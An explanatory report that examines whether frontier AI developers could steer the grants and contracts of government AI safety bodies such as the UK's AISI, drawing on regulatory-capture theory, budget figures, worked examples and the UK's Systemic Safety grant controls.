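# Can developers capture the money a government AI safety body hands out?

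## What do government AI safety bodies pay for, and what would capture of that money mean?

A government AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and supports research into making them safer. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. Most of their work involves safety evaluations, which are tests of an AI system's behaviour and abilities in areas such as cyber attacks or the misuse of chemistry and biology.

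The systems that safety bodies test belong to a handful of developers, the companies that build and sell the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some safety bodies also pay outside organisations to carry out research and evaluations. Developers have good reason to care how that money is spent, because a funded study may expose a fault in their products or produce a technique they can use for free. Araujo and colleagues note that by 2024 analysts had described the institutes' closeness to industry as productive but worried that it could compromise their impartiality.

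The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in most documents about its budget. The EU AI Office also does evaluations, but unlike the other two it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Canada has the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which has similar initials to the American unit but no connection with it.

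### Staff, grants and contracts

A government can employ people to do safety work. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026. When they test a model themselves, the government picks the questions, runs the tests and writes up the results. The money goes on salaries and computing time, and none of it goes to outside researchers. The staff still depend on the developer's goodwill to see a model before its release, because AISI's relationships with the companies are voluntary.

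A grant pays an outside organisation for research that the organisation has largely designed itself. The AI Security Institute (AISI) funds research on AI security through its Challenge Fund, which offers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to its page *Grants*. The fund is worth £5 million in total, as Government Technology reported in *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Researchers propose a project and AISI decides whether to fund it. The recipient must report on progress and make a proper attempt at the work, but does not have to produce any particular finding.

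Under a contract, by contrast, the government is a customer. It might hire a testing firm to run a set of cyber evaluations on a named model by a fixed date, and the firm must deliver what the contract specifies. Under the US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own use, and a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that agency staff take a substantial part in the work.

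A funding scheme can combine features of a grant and a contract. AISI's Challenge Fund awards grants, but shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a member of AISI's staff, and AISI normally pays recipients monthly in arrears, against milestones.

A company that wanted to steer the work would have to influence different people under each arrangement. For in-house work, the managers who set priorities have the discretion. In a grant scheme, it belongs first to whoever writes the call for proposals and picks the winners, and then to the researchers. In a contract, most of the discretion lies in writing the specification and choosing the supplier. Grants and contracts together are "awards", and the public organisation that makes them is the "funding body".

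### How much money there is

AISI has by far the clearest and largest budget. The British government's Spending Review of June 2025 gave it £240 million of the £2 billion for AI, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine gives the period for the £2 billion as 2026–27 to 2029–30, which would make AISI's share about £60 million a year. The column in Mint puts the annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million, without giving a period for spending it.

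The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, correctly gives the American centre's budget as $10 million a year. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, describes $55 million as the centre's operating budget and its largest allocation ever. Both figures come from one paragraph of the explanatory statement to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. That paragraph provides at least $55 million for all of NIST's research and measurement work on AI and, within that, up to $10 million for the centre. Cummings mistook the total for the centre's share, although a breakdown later in the same post assigns the centre only $10 million.

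The centre also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's own budget office, lists a slightly different figure of $11.0 million, and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. That request has not yet been funded. In late November 2026, the US government was still running largely at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that lasts until December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

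Estimates of the funding gap between the two countries depend on the figures used. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, says AISI had almost six times the American funding. At around $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £60 million to £66 million is roughly $78 million to $86 million, which fits the Associated Press's ratio better.

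The available totals for the EU and Canada are older. A 2024 table by Araujo and colleagues lists €46.5 million of setup funding for the EU AI Office and C$50 million for the Canadian institute. Both sums date from the bodies' launch, and neither is an annual budget.

| Body | Budget | Known money for outside work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £240m for 2026–27 to 2029–30, about £60m a year; £120m more announced in October 2026 | Challenge Fund, £5m; Alignment Project, £27m from AISI and other donors; 20 Systemic Safety grants |
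| CAISSI (US) | Up to $10m for fiscal year 2026 | The appropriations paragraph sets no amount |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m at setup (2024 figure) | The 2024 table gives only the total |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m (2024 figure) | The 2024 table gives only the total |

For AISI, these numbers allow a rough but not precise estimate of the share that goes to outsiders. The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, total £32 million, or about 13 per cent of the £240 million. This comparison overstates AISI's own spending on the two schemes, because other donors supplied part of the money and both schemes began before the four-year budget did. It also leaves out the Systemic Safety grants and all contracts. With those reservations, the figures suggest that AISI spends most of its budget on its own staff and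 computing.

### Where developers stand towards the money

A developer can receive awards, co-fund them, supply computing power or model access, or be the subject of the funded work. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

At AISI, a company receiving the money seems to be the rarest of the four. The Challenge Fund is open to researchers at academic institutions and non-profit organisations, which excludes the developers. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the Alignment Project's first awards and describes three winners: LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; a group around two economists at Yale and MIT; and a pair of researchers at Stanford. None of them is a developer in the sense used here. These documents give no evidence that AISI's awards go to the companies it tests, but AISI picked the three projects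 as illustrations, so they show little about the other 57, and the Challenge Fund's eligibility rule applies only to that scheme.

British AI companies do receive public money through other programmes. HM Treasury's October 2026 package included £60 million for a fund that invests directly in British AI firms and another £60 million for a procurement scheme whose subjects include AI security and assurance. Both programmes exist to build up domestic industry, so a company that wins money from them is using them as the government intended.

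Developers are co-funders in at least one important case, the Alignment Project. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have all joined it as partners, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's £27 million.

Developers are much more often suppliers, because a safety body cannot evaluate a closed model unless the developer gives it access. AISI had early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company at first restricted because of its cyber attack abilities. Supplies can also be worth more than the public contribution. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. Credits are prepaid use of a company's models. Their face value depends on prices that the company sets, so £200 million in credits probably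 costs the donors much less than that. But the credits could determine which models the laboratory's scientists build their work around.

Finally, a developer is the subject of nearly every evaluation of a frontier model, whoever pays for it. Basic research is different. One of the Stanford researchers' aims, for example, is to make the training of AI systems more predictable, and a result there would apply to every developer without being an assessment of any one of them. Being the subject gives a company a motive to influence the work, but it can do so only if it also controls something the researchers need.

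### What counts as capture

The classic account of capture is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler. He argued that an industry typically obtains regulation for itself and that the rules then work mainly to its advantage, although many people assumed, and still do, that governments regulate industries to protect the public. In his explanation, a rule worth millions to a few firms may cost each citizen pennies, so the firms organise and offer politicians votes and campaign money, while most citizens never hear of the rule.

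Stigler also thought established firms would gain more from asking for barriers to entry than for cash subsidies, because newcomers arrive to share a subsidy unless something keeps them out. On that reasoning, a large AI developer has little use for a £200,000 grant. It has more to gain from influencing which risks a public body studies, or from an official test that smaller rivals struggle to pass.

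This approach tempts people to assume that if a policy benefits an industry, the industry must have obtained it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss objected to this habit in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a collection they edited. They define capture as regulation turning consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, because of the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

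Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation is still worth having, but the industry's influence has reduced its benefits. Weak capture is the more realistic worry for research funding, since a fund that avoids a few awkward questions can still pay for research that answers the rest well.

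Most AI safety bodies do not regulate anyone, so the definition of capture needs a small change to fit them. For these bodies, capture is a lasting shift in their decisions, caused by the industry, away from the public interest and towards the industry's. If the shift is in which questions get funded, it is agenda capture. This can happen even if every funded researcher is honest and every published result is correct.

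Capture differs from fraud because it can be lawful, and a captured funding body may follow all of its own rules. A recipient who invents expenses or falsifies data commits fraud by breaking the rules of an award, usually in secret and for private gain.

Political interference should also be distinguished from capture. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Such pressure comes from the government of the day and would amount to capture only if developers had brought it about. Still, critics quoted in the same report fear that findings could be softened for the industry's sake as a result.

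Legitimate industry input is the hardest thing to distinguish from capture, because it too can change what a government does. The British trade association techUK asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the 2026 Budget, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the extra £120 million "a welcome win". In the United States, OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. Neither request looks like capture, because both were made publicly and more money for testing is hard to describe as against the public interest. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also said the centre could use more resources, and that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thought it would need nearer $100 million a year.

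These cases suggest a working test with three parts: what did the public body decide, what would it have decided without the developer's influence, and who gained from the difference? In the British example, the decision is known, but whether ministers would have found the £120 million without techUK is not. At least part of the gain went to the public, so the claim of capture fails on the third part of the test even if the lobbying worked.

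The second part is usually harder to show, because nobody can observe the decision a body would otherwise have made. An early draft of a research agenda, or a ranking of proposals from before a donor joined, can come close by showing what changed. A comparable fund without developer money can also help. If such evidence shows that a developer's action changed a decision, the influence is proven, but it is capture only if it causes a lasting shift against the public interest. If a developer had a motive and a workable route but no record shows what would have happened otherwise, the influence is only plausible. A donation or a former employer on a reviewer's CV, if not linked to any decision, is an appearance of influence. It can damage trust in a public body, but it is not evidence that anyone has steered the body's money.

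## By what routes could a developer steer money it does not control?

A public research fund relies on outsiders to suggest problems worth studying, judge proposals, supply AI models and do the research. A developer can help with most of this, and each kind of help could let it steer the money, even if it has no vote on how the fund spends it.

### Why funders know less than the people they pay

Economists call this kind of dependence a principal-agent problem. The principal has money but lacks the skill to do the work it wants done, so it pays an agent who can do it. The principal usually knows less about the work than the agent does. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, describes public research as a chain of such relationships. Voters delegate to elected representatives, who delegate to government agencies, which delegate to recipients of grants and contracts. Guston quotes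 the geologist John Wesley Powell, who told a US congressional commission in 1884 that the law could not directly control scientific work because researchers had to keep modifying the work as they went.

This gap in knowledge creates two problems. Before an award, a funder may pick the wrong recipient because it cannot tell who is able or who shares its aims (adverse selection). Afterwards, the recipient may do less than it promised, or something else, because the funder cannot easily check (moral hazard). Guston's example is the old laboratory habit of holding back part of one project's budget to pay for another, usually more exploratory one.

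*Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) summarises the political scientist Dietmar Braun's argument that a description of research funding must include a third party, the funding agency, between politicians and scientists. The agency needs the scientists' cooperation so much that it can drift towards their interests. In the decades after the Second World War, research councils seemed at times to be "captured" by scientists, though by 2003 Braun and Guston thought politicians were gaining the upper hand.

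AI safety adds a fourth party, the developer, which knows things about its own models that ministers, funding bodies and most researchers do not. A researcher may also answer to two principals, a public fund that pays the salaries and a developer that provides the model. Braun and Guston regard having several principals as an advantage for the agent, here the researcher, but that seems less likely if one principal controls something the researcher cannot get elsewhere.

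### When the watchdog has something to gain

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models mathematically what happens when a firm can do favours for the agency that oversees it. The model has three levels: Congress, a regulatory agency and a firm. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress does not. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and claim that it found nothing, and Congress cannot tell whether that is true.

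Silence is valuable to an efficient firm, because Congress then pays it more than it needs. Call this extra profit R. The firm would gladly share some of it with the agency, but favours are wasteful. A favour worth £1 to the agency costs the firm £(1 + λ), where λ covers the legal risk, the cost of organising the favour and the fact that officials would usually prefer cash. The best favour the firm can afford is therefore worth R ÷ (1 + λ) to the agency. To keep the agency honest, Congress must offer it a bonus B for producing proof, such that

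(1 + λ) × B ≥ R.

For example, if silence is worth £1 million to the firm and λ is 1, the bonus must be at least £500,000. Congress can also reduce R by changing the firm's contract so that the firm earns less from hidden information. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should do both.

Laffont and Tirole think bribes are uncommon. The other favours they list are the prospect of a later job, personal friendships, restraint in criticising the agency in public, and help through politicians who have power over the agency.

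Most AI safety bodies do not set prices or profits, so the formula does not transfer directly, but the problem of silence does. If an evaluator reports finding no dangerous ability, a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the ability was absent, the search was poor or the evaluator kept quiet. The model also gives an advantage to groups that benefit from hidden information. Consumers in the model want the truth to come out, so they have no reason to pay for silence, and their ability to organise gives them no influence over the outcome. The model assumes that Congress cares only about the general welfare, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification.

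### Writing the agenda

A developer can influence a fund before anyone writes a proposal, by suggesting which topics it should cover. The funding body asks experts which problems matter most, and the developer's staff send a detailed, well-informed answer. Some of their topics go into the call for proposals. Researchers then write projects to fit the call, and honest reviewers choose the best of them.

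Developers' own research gives some idea of where they might steer the money. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 per cent were on making better use of human feedback in training, and 24 per cent were on translating a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Only one involved building small examples of deceptive or otherwise badly behaved AI to study. None dealt specifically with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or with keeping a model under control if its aims differ from its developer's.

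Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives as explanations: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback, for instance, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies had a commercial reason to work on it. The count leaves out unpublished research and is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to what the companies are doing today. But it shows how a company's priorities can differ from the public's without bad faith. Delaney and colleagues suggested that some neglected topics might progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities. If developers' preferences also shape the public call, those topics could lack both company and public funding.

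A developer could also steer money through the criteria for scoring proposals. In *Auction Design and Favoritism* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989), the official who designs a bidding contest can favour one bidder by choosing weights that suit it or by misreporting a quality that nobody else can check. One of the paper's examples is how American utilities bought electricity. Virginia Power gave economic factors a weight of 70 per cent, while Boston Edison gave price only 25 per cent, plus some weight for related factors. Both scoring systems looked objective, but the same bidder could do well under one and badly under the other.

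If nobody can verify the official's opinion of quality, the best defence in the model is to treat the bidders alike regardless of quality. This may be tolerable when buying electricity, but a research fund that ignored quality would be pointless, so it has to trust somebody's judgement.

Dated drafts of a call, together with the comments officials received on each, would be the best evidence that a developer had influenced the agenda. If a topic disappeared after a developer objected and the officials recorded no scientific reason, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. A call that merely matches a developer's interests is much weaker evidence, because the developer and the officials may have noticed the same problem. Any single award may also not show the influence. *Principals, agents and research programmes*, an article on research programmes in Britain and Europe, criticises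 principal-agent theory for missing the cumulative and collective effects of principal-agent relationships. An investigator would need to look for agenda capture across the whole portfolio, including the topics nobody could apply for.

### How £5 million could steer £15 million

A hypothetical fund shows why the timing matters. A public body has £10 million and receives 20 proposals that cost £1 million each. Reviewers rank them, and public money alone would cover the top ten. A developer then offers another £5 million.

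If the developer pays into a common pot and has no further say, its contribution is pooled money. The fund continues down the same list and pays for the projects ranked 11 to 15. The developer has increased the amount of research without influencing which projects come next.

With earmarked money, the developer chooses what its contribution pays for. Suppose it picks ranks 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. The public £10 million still goes to the top ten. Compared with pooling, ranks 16, 18 and 20 are funded instead of ranks 11, 13 and 15, so the developer has redirected £3 million. It could redirect at most its whole £5 million, by choosing ranks 16 to 20.

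The result is different if the developer picks its five from the top ten. Say it pays for ranks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The public body then has £5 million to spare and spends it on ranks 11 to 15. Ranks 1 to 15 all get funded, as they would have with pooled money. The developer gets its name on five excellent projects, and perhaps an early look at the results, but its choice has not changed the list. This depends on the public body keeping the £5 million. If the finance ministry took it back, only ten projects would go ahead, and the donation would have saved the taxpayer money without adding any research.

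The developer's influence can be much larger if it begins before anyone applies. For example, officials might expect the developer not to donate to a fund that tests its products, so they rewrite the call around general methods for making AI more reliable. Different researchers would then apply, reviewers would use different criteria, and all 15 winners could be projects that the original call would have rejected. By donating £5 million, the developer would have steered up to £15 million, two-thirds of it public.

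| Arrangement | What the fund supports | Money the developer redirects, compared with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money | Ranks 1 to 15 | None |
| Developer picks five outside the top ten | Ranks 1 to 10 and the developer's five | Up to £5m |
| Developer picks five inside the top ten | Ranks 1 to 15 | None, if the freed public money stays in the fund |
| Officials rewrite the call to attract the developer | Up to 15 different projects | Up to £15m, including £10m of public money |

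In the last case, the developer may not have asked for anything. The officials guessed what it wanted, so its money changed the decision, but the intent that Carpenter and Moss require for capture is missing.

The public may not be worse off either. The fifteen new projects would be worth less in total than the original ten only if they were worth, on average, less than two-thirds as much. A slightly distorted fund with the developer's money could therefore do more good than an undistorted fund without it. But the developer might have given the same £5 million without the rewrite, in which case pooling the money under the original call would have done more good.

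If reviewers ranked the proposals before the developer made its choices, their ranking would be enough to tell the first three arrangements apart. It would not show that the call for proposals had been rewritten, because every proposal they ranked would already be a response to the new wording.

### Lending experts to the fund

Few people understand frontier models well, and many of these experts work for developers or used to, so a funding body that wants competent advisers will find some of them in the industry. An adviser can suggest a milder version of a research question that is awkward for developers. A reviewer can mark down a project that might embarrass an employer, and colleagues who know less may accept the technical reasons given.

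A single reviewer's low score may be enough to change a result. Suppose five reviewers would each give a proposal 8 out of 10. If one of them gives it 5 instead, the average falls from 8 to 7.4, which could move the proposal from rank 10 to rank 11 and lose it the award. One low score would not prove bias, since experts often disagree, but an investigator could compare each industry reviewer's scores with those of other reviewers on the same proposals and check whether the gap widens when the reviewer's employer has a stake in the result.

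There is a good argument for using these people anyway. The CFA Institute, a professional body for the investment industry, has described a similar situation in finance, where firms know more than their regulators, who therefore cannot do their job without frequent contact with them. It is difficult to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. An engineer from a developer may be the only person on a panel who realises that a proposed test cannot work. Excluding everyone like that would make the fund's adverse selection worse.

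Developers and the public also sometimes want the same thing. No developer wants its model to help someone make a biological weapon, so its advice on how to test for that ability may be both self-interested and right. Its advice on whether to publish the results needs more caution, because its interests are more likely to differ from the public's on that question.

### Model access, computing power and the threat to withdraw

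An evaluator can discover only what its access allows. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper on general-purpose AI models, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out that results can change considerably with the method of testing. Evaluators may write different prompts, connect the model to software that helps it complete tasks, or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Meta, for example, tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests. The test was a poor guide to the real risk because it did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by fine-tuning.

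A developer could produce the same blind spot in a publicly funded evaluation by giving the evaluator only chat access to the finished product, and would not need to change the report.

Limits on computing power can have a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator that can run only 20 attempts has about a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 98 per cent. If the developer supplies the computing power or model credits, it can influence how likely the evaluator is to find the problem, perhaps without intending to.

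A record of what access the evaluator asked for, what it received and when would help to expose this. A refusal can be legitimate, because wider access can increase the risk that someone steals the model. It looks more suspicious if the developer gives the same access to a friendlier evaluator, or imposes restrictions only after the evaluator has said what it plans to test.

Where access is voluntary, as it is for AISI, a developer can also threaten to withhold its next model. The threat would work if officials valued early access more than the award or publication in dispute. They might then choose a less critical contractor, delay a report or drop a question from a funding call. The developer may not have to make the threat, because officials can see that a dispute could put their access at risk. An explicit threat may be recorded in an email or meeting note, but without one, an investigator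 would have to check whether access became worse after critical findings, or whether officials recorded concern about access when they changed a decision.

Withdrawal would also hurt the developer, which would lose free expert testing, attract bad publicity and strengthen the case for compulsory access. The threat is therefore more believable from a company that has little use for the tests.

The law can also weaken it. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also demand information, order a model off the market and, in extreme cases, impose fines. But a law does not remove the need for cooperation. Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce to keep evaluation standards up to date and list commitments from developers that would help it succeed.

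### What an evaluator gains by being lenient

An evaluator may not need any threat to go easy on a developer if the developer decides who gets the next contract. Let V be the value of future work. The evaluator has a chance *a* of being rehired after a lenient report and a smaller chance *b* after a harsh one. There is also a chance *d* that somebody discovers the leniency, which would cost the evaluator a penalty F in fines, repayments and lost business. On average, the evaluator can expect

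- *a* × V − *d* × F from a lenient report, and
- *b* × V from a harsh one.

Leniency pays when the first amount is larger than the second, or

(*a* − *b*) × V > *d* × F.

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator has a 0.9 chance of being rehired after a lenient report and a 0.5 chance after a harsh one, and the future work is worth £2 million. Leniency has a 0.1 chance of being detected, and the penalty is £3 million. Being lenient gains the evaluator an expected 0.4 × £2 million, or £0.8 million, and costs it an expected 0.1 × £3 million, or £0.3 million. The evaluator is £0.5 million better off on average if it is lenient.

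Enforcement would have to be much stricter to reverse this. If only one factor changed, either the chance of detection would have to rise from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent, or the penalty would have to rise to £8 million. Detection is also difficult because, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, an evaluator that hid a problem can claim that it found nothing.

A lenient evaluator gains nothing if the developer has no direct or indirect say in who gets the work. If a public body assigns the work by lottery, the chance of future work is the same after either report, so *a* − *b* is zero, but a lenient evaluator still faces the expected cost of £0.3 million. If the developer can veto an evaluator, or refuse to give a harsh one access to its next model, *a* and *b* differ again, even though a public body signs the contract.

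The calculation assumes evaluators care only about money, which is unfair to many of them. Some would report a fault no matter how much money they lost by doing so. Others might value a reputation for toughness because different clients will pay for it, which would make *b* larger. But if developers choose among several firms, the more accommodating ones could win more work over time, even if nobody consciously softens a report.

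### Later jobs

Much the same reasoning applies to officials who hope to work for a developer. V is then the value of the future job, and *a* and *b* are the chances of getting it after a mild or a strict decision. Laffont and Tirole quote a warning from J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defence, that officers who control contractors too strictly might damage their chances of a second career.

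These moves are common in finance. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. The figure does not show whether any of them had done favours beforehand. To find out, an investigator would need to compare an official's decisions in the months before leaving with the same person's earlier decisions and with those of colleagues who stayed.

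The prospect of a job with a developer can also encourage good work, because a developer that wants to hire a skilled evaluator may be impressed by someone who found a serious fault in its model. A safety body that banned its staff from ever joining the industry would probably also lose many good applicants.

### Shared outlook

Some officials may favour an industry even though they want nothing from it. Kwak, a legal scholar, calls this "cultural capture". He attributes it to people being more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those with higher status and those they know socially. An official at a safety body might know a developer's scientist as a former classmate, a famous researcher and a friend.

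Kwak supports this with experiments from psychology and economics. In one, the experimenters labelled some people "stars" more or less at random, but said the label reflected their results in a trivia quiz. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Experiments like this show that status can influence people for no good reason, but their setting is very different from a government office. Kwak's real-world example is the rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators who might not understand the new mathematical models of risk had to choose between an old method that everyone knew was wrong and a new one that famous economists supported.

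Kwak expects the effect to be strongest where the subject is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it. AI safety fits that description fairly well, especially at a body with a $10 million budget. But culture can also protect an agency. Kwak contrasts financial regulators, who tended to identify with banks, with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often join to protect the environment. People who join an AI safety body because they worry about AI may be similarly hard to win over.

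The main difficulty with cultural capture is proving it. Officials may agree with a company because they like its staff or because the company is right, and they may not know which. Kwak thinks nobody will be able to prove in most cases that culture decided the outcome. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), replying to critics who had asked how he could show that cultural capture happens at all.

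Researchers have since tried to make the idea easier to test. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, used ethnography, the close observation of the people concerned, to study digital trade provisions in international agreements. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review, combined the ideas it found into five concepts and proposed 33 behavioural signs. These signs can show that an agency is at risk, but linking them to a particular award would still require evidence of how officials made the decision.

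A funding body could publish how many meetings it holds with developers, independent researchers and public-interest groups, which would at least show whose arguments its officials hear most often. Kwak quotes a similar count from Gary Gensler, then head of the US derivatives regulator, whose agency held 475 meetings in five months while it was writing new rules after the financial crisis. Gensler estimated that more than 90 per cent were probably with larger institutions or corporations.

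## How does a public body keep control of a grant or contract?

Each of these routes depends on a government decision, such as what to put in a call for proposals, which project to pick or whether a final report is good enough. Governments have rules for all of these decisions. Most of the rules exist to prevent fraud, waste and favouritism, so they are better at catching people who break them than at catching a developer that steers a fund lawfully.

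The Systemic AI Safety Grants, which AISI launched in 2024, show how the controls work together. "Systemic" safety means protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than making the models themselves safer. The scheme offered up to £200,000 per project. AISI ran it with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder.

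### Before anyone scores a proposal

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began by deciding what the money was for. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, which answers applicants' questions, describes a deliberately broad scope. Researchers could study how AI might harm the economy, national infrastructure or sectors such as health and education over the next two to five years, and how to limit the harm. The UK government's functional standard for grants requires a scheme like this to have a business case and a named senior official, which makes somebody answerable for the choice of topic. Neither requirement shows whose advice shaped that choice, so agenda capture can occur even when a scheme meets both.

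AISI had an obvious reason to leave the testing of models out of the scope, because its staff were already doing it in-house. The exclusion could also have suited a developer, which might well prefer public money to go on society's defences rather than on faults in its products. The planned second phase matters more, because AISI expected the first projects to help guide its later, larger grants. Early recipients could therefore influence the next agenda, and a developer that had helped with their projects could have had some of that influence.

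Companies are not eligible for AISI's Challenge Fund, but the Systemic grants did not exclude them. A project leader could work for a British research organisation or for a business that could lawfully receive a UK subsidy, and the conditions did not specifically rule out frontier developers.

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 applies when public money gives a business an advantage that could affect competition. The public body must consider, for example, whether the subsidy is proportionate and would change what the business does, and a competitor can challenge the decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Small awards are exempt from most of these duties. A business can receive up to £315,000 of "minimal financial assistance" over three financial years, and a single Systemic grant would fit under that limit. In any case, the Act protects competitors and markets, so a subsidy can comply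 with it and still pay for research that avoids an awkward question.

A developer could also join as a "project partner", an outside organisation that contributes money or help in kind, such as access to a model. The partner and the recipient agree between themselves who is entitled to the results, within the subsidy rules. Suppose a university needs a developer's model to study how hospitals would cope with a faulty AI system. The developer could offer free access in return for an early look at the results, or for a say in which faults the researchers simulate.

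AISI required information about partners and their contributions only after a proposal had reached the shortlist. Through due diligence, it could then find out that a developer was involved, but it would be much less likely to find out that the researchers had designed a milder study months earlier so that the developer would agree to join.

### Choosing the winners

The reviewers who scored the applications came from outside both AISI and UKRI. Their scores narrowed the field, an expert panel assessed the shortlisted proposals, and AISI made the final selection on the basis of the panel's recommendations. A biased reviewer could not choose a winner alone under this arrangement, and an official who ignored the panel would leave a visible gap between its recommendations and the final list. (The Alignment Project, which has developers among its donors, has a procedure of its own.)

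British research councils expect reviewers to declare conflicts of interest, such as a job with the applicant or a recent collaboration. This works for facts that a reviewer can write on a form, but it does not work well when a reviewer hopes to join a developer next year or has come to see AI risk as the developer's staff do.

AISI also said that it might shortlist partly at random, which could reduce the effect of reviewer bias. Suppose ten proposals can go forward. Under a strict cut-off, a reviewer who pushes a proposal from rank 10 to rank 11 knocks it out. If instead the top five go straight through and the next ten enter a draw for the other five places, ranks 10 and 11 both have a 50 per cent chance, so the same push makes no difference. Bias can still matter at the edges of the draw, where a fall from rank 5 to 6, or from 15 to 16, lowers a proposal's chance by 50 percentage points.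 That is half the drop that a one-place fall can cause under the strict cut-off. A lottery also cannot help projects that nobody proposed because the call left no room for them.

The final selection also had to fit the programme's objectives, which gave AISI some discretion. A funding body needs that discretion, if only to avoid paying for five versions of the same project. But an official worried about a developer's reaction could also use it to drop a proposal that the panel liked. The functional standard makes competition the default for government grants and requires officials to justify a direct award in the business case, but officials can still make the most important choice in the final selection, after a proper competition. The evidence to ask for would be written reasons for each departure from the panel's ranking.

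### Paying for the work and checking it

UKRI pays the lead organisation under its standard terms. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but they must make every reasonable effort to spread the knowledge and must release any software under an open-source licence. These terms help protect against a partner that wants to suppress a result. However, UKRI can agree to an exception in writing, and "reasonable effort" may leave room for delay if the researchers have signed a separate contract with a developer that restricts what they can publish about its model.

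Some of the control passes further down the chain of delegation that Guston describes. Up to 30 per cent of a grant can go to international partners, so £60,000 of a £200,000 award could go abroad. The British organisation pays the partners and carries out due diligence on them. It did not have to submit evidence of those checks with its application, but UKRI could examine the checks later as part of its routine assurance.

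Once the work began, programme officers from AISI and EPSRC were to keep in regular contact with the recipients, who had to present their work in progress at meetings. An officer can see that a project is late or that a tool does not work, but a dropped experiment is easier to miss. If researchers leave one out because a developer would dislike it, they can describe the remaining experiments accurately in a report that looks complete. The officer would have to compare the report with the original proposal and ask why the plan had changed.

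The last check is an audit, which usually focuses on how the money was spent. In the United States, an organisation that spends $1 million or more of federal award money in a year must undergo a "single audit" of its accounts and its compliance with the award rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a policy memo from early 2025, says that audits of grant recipients typically focus on fraud and financial mistakes. It also says that agencies recover money over procedural failures but almost never withhold it when recipients break the substantive requirements of a grant law. An auditor can confirm that a laboratory bought $50,000 of computing time, but could rarely judge whether it ran the right experiments.

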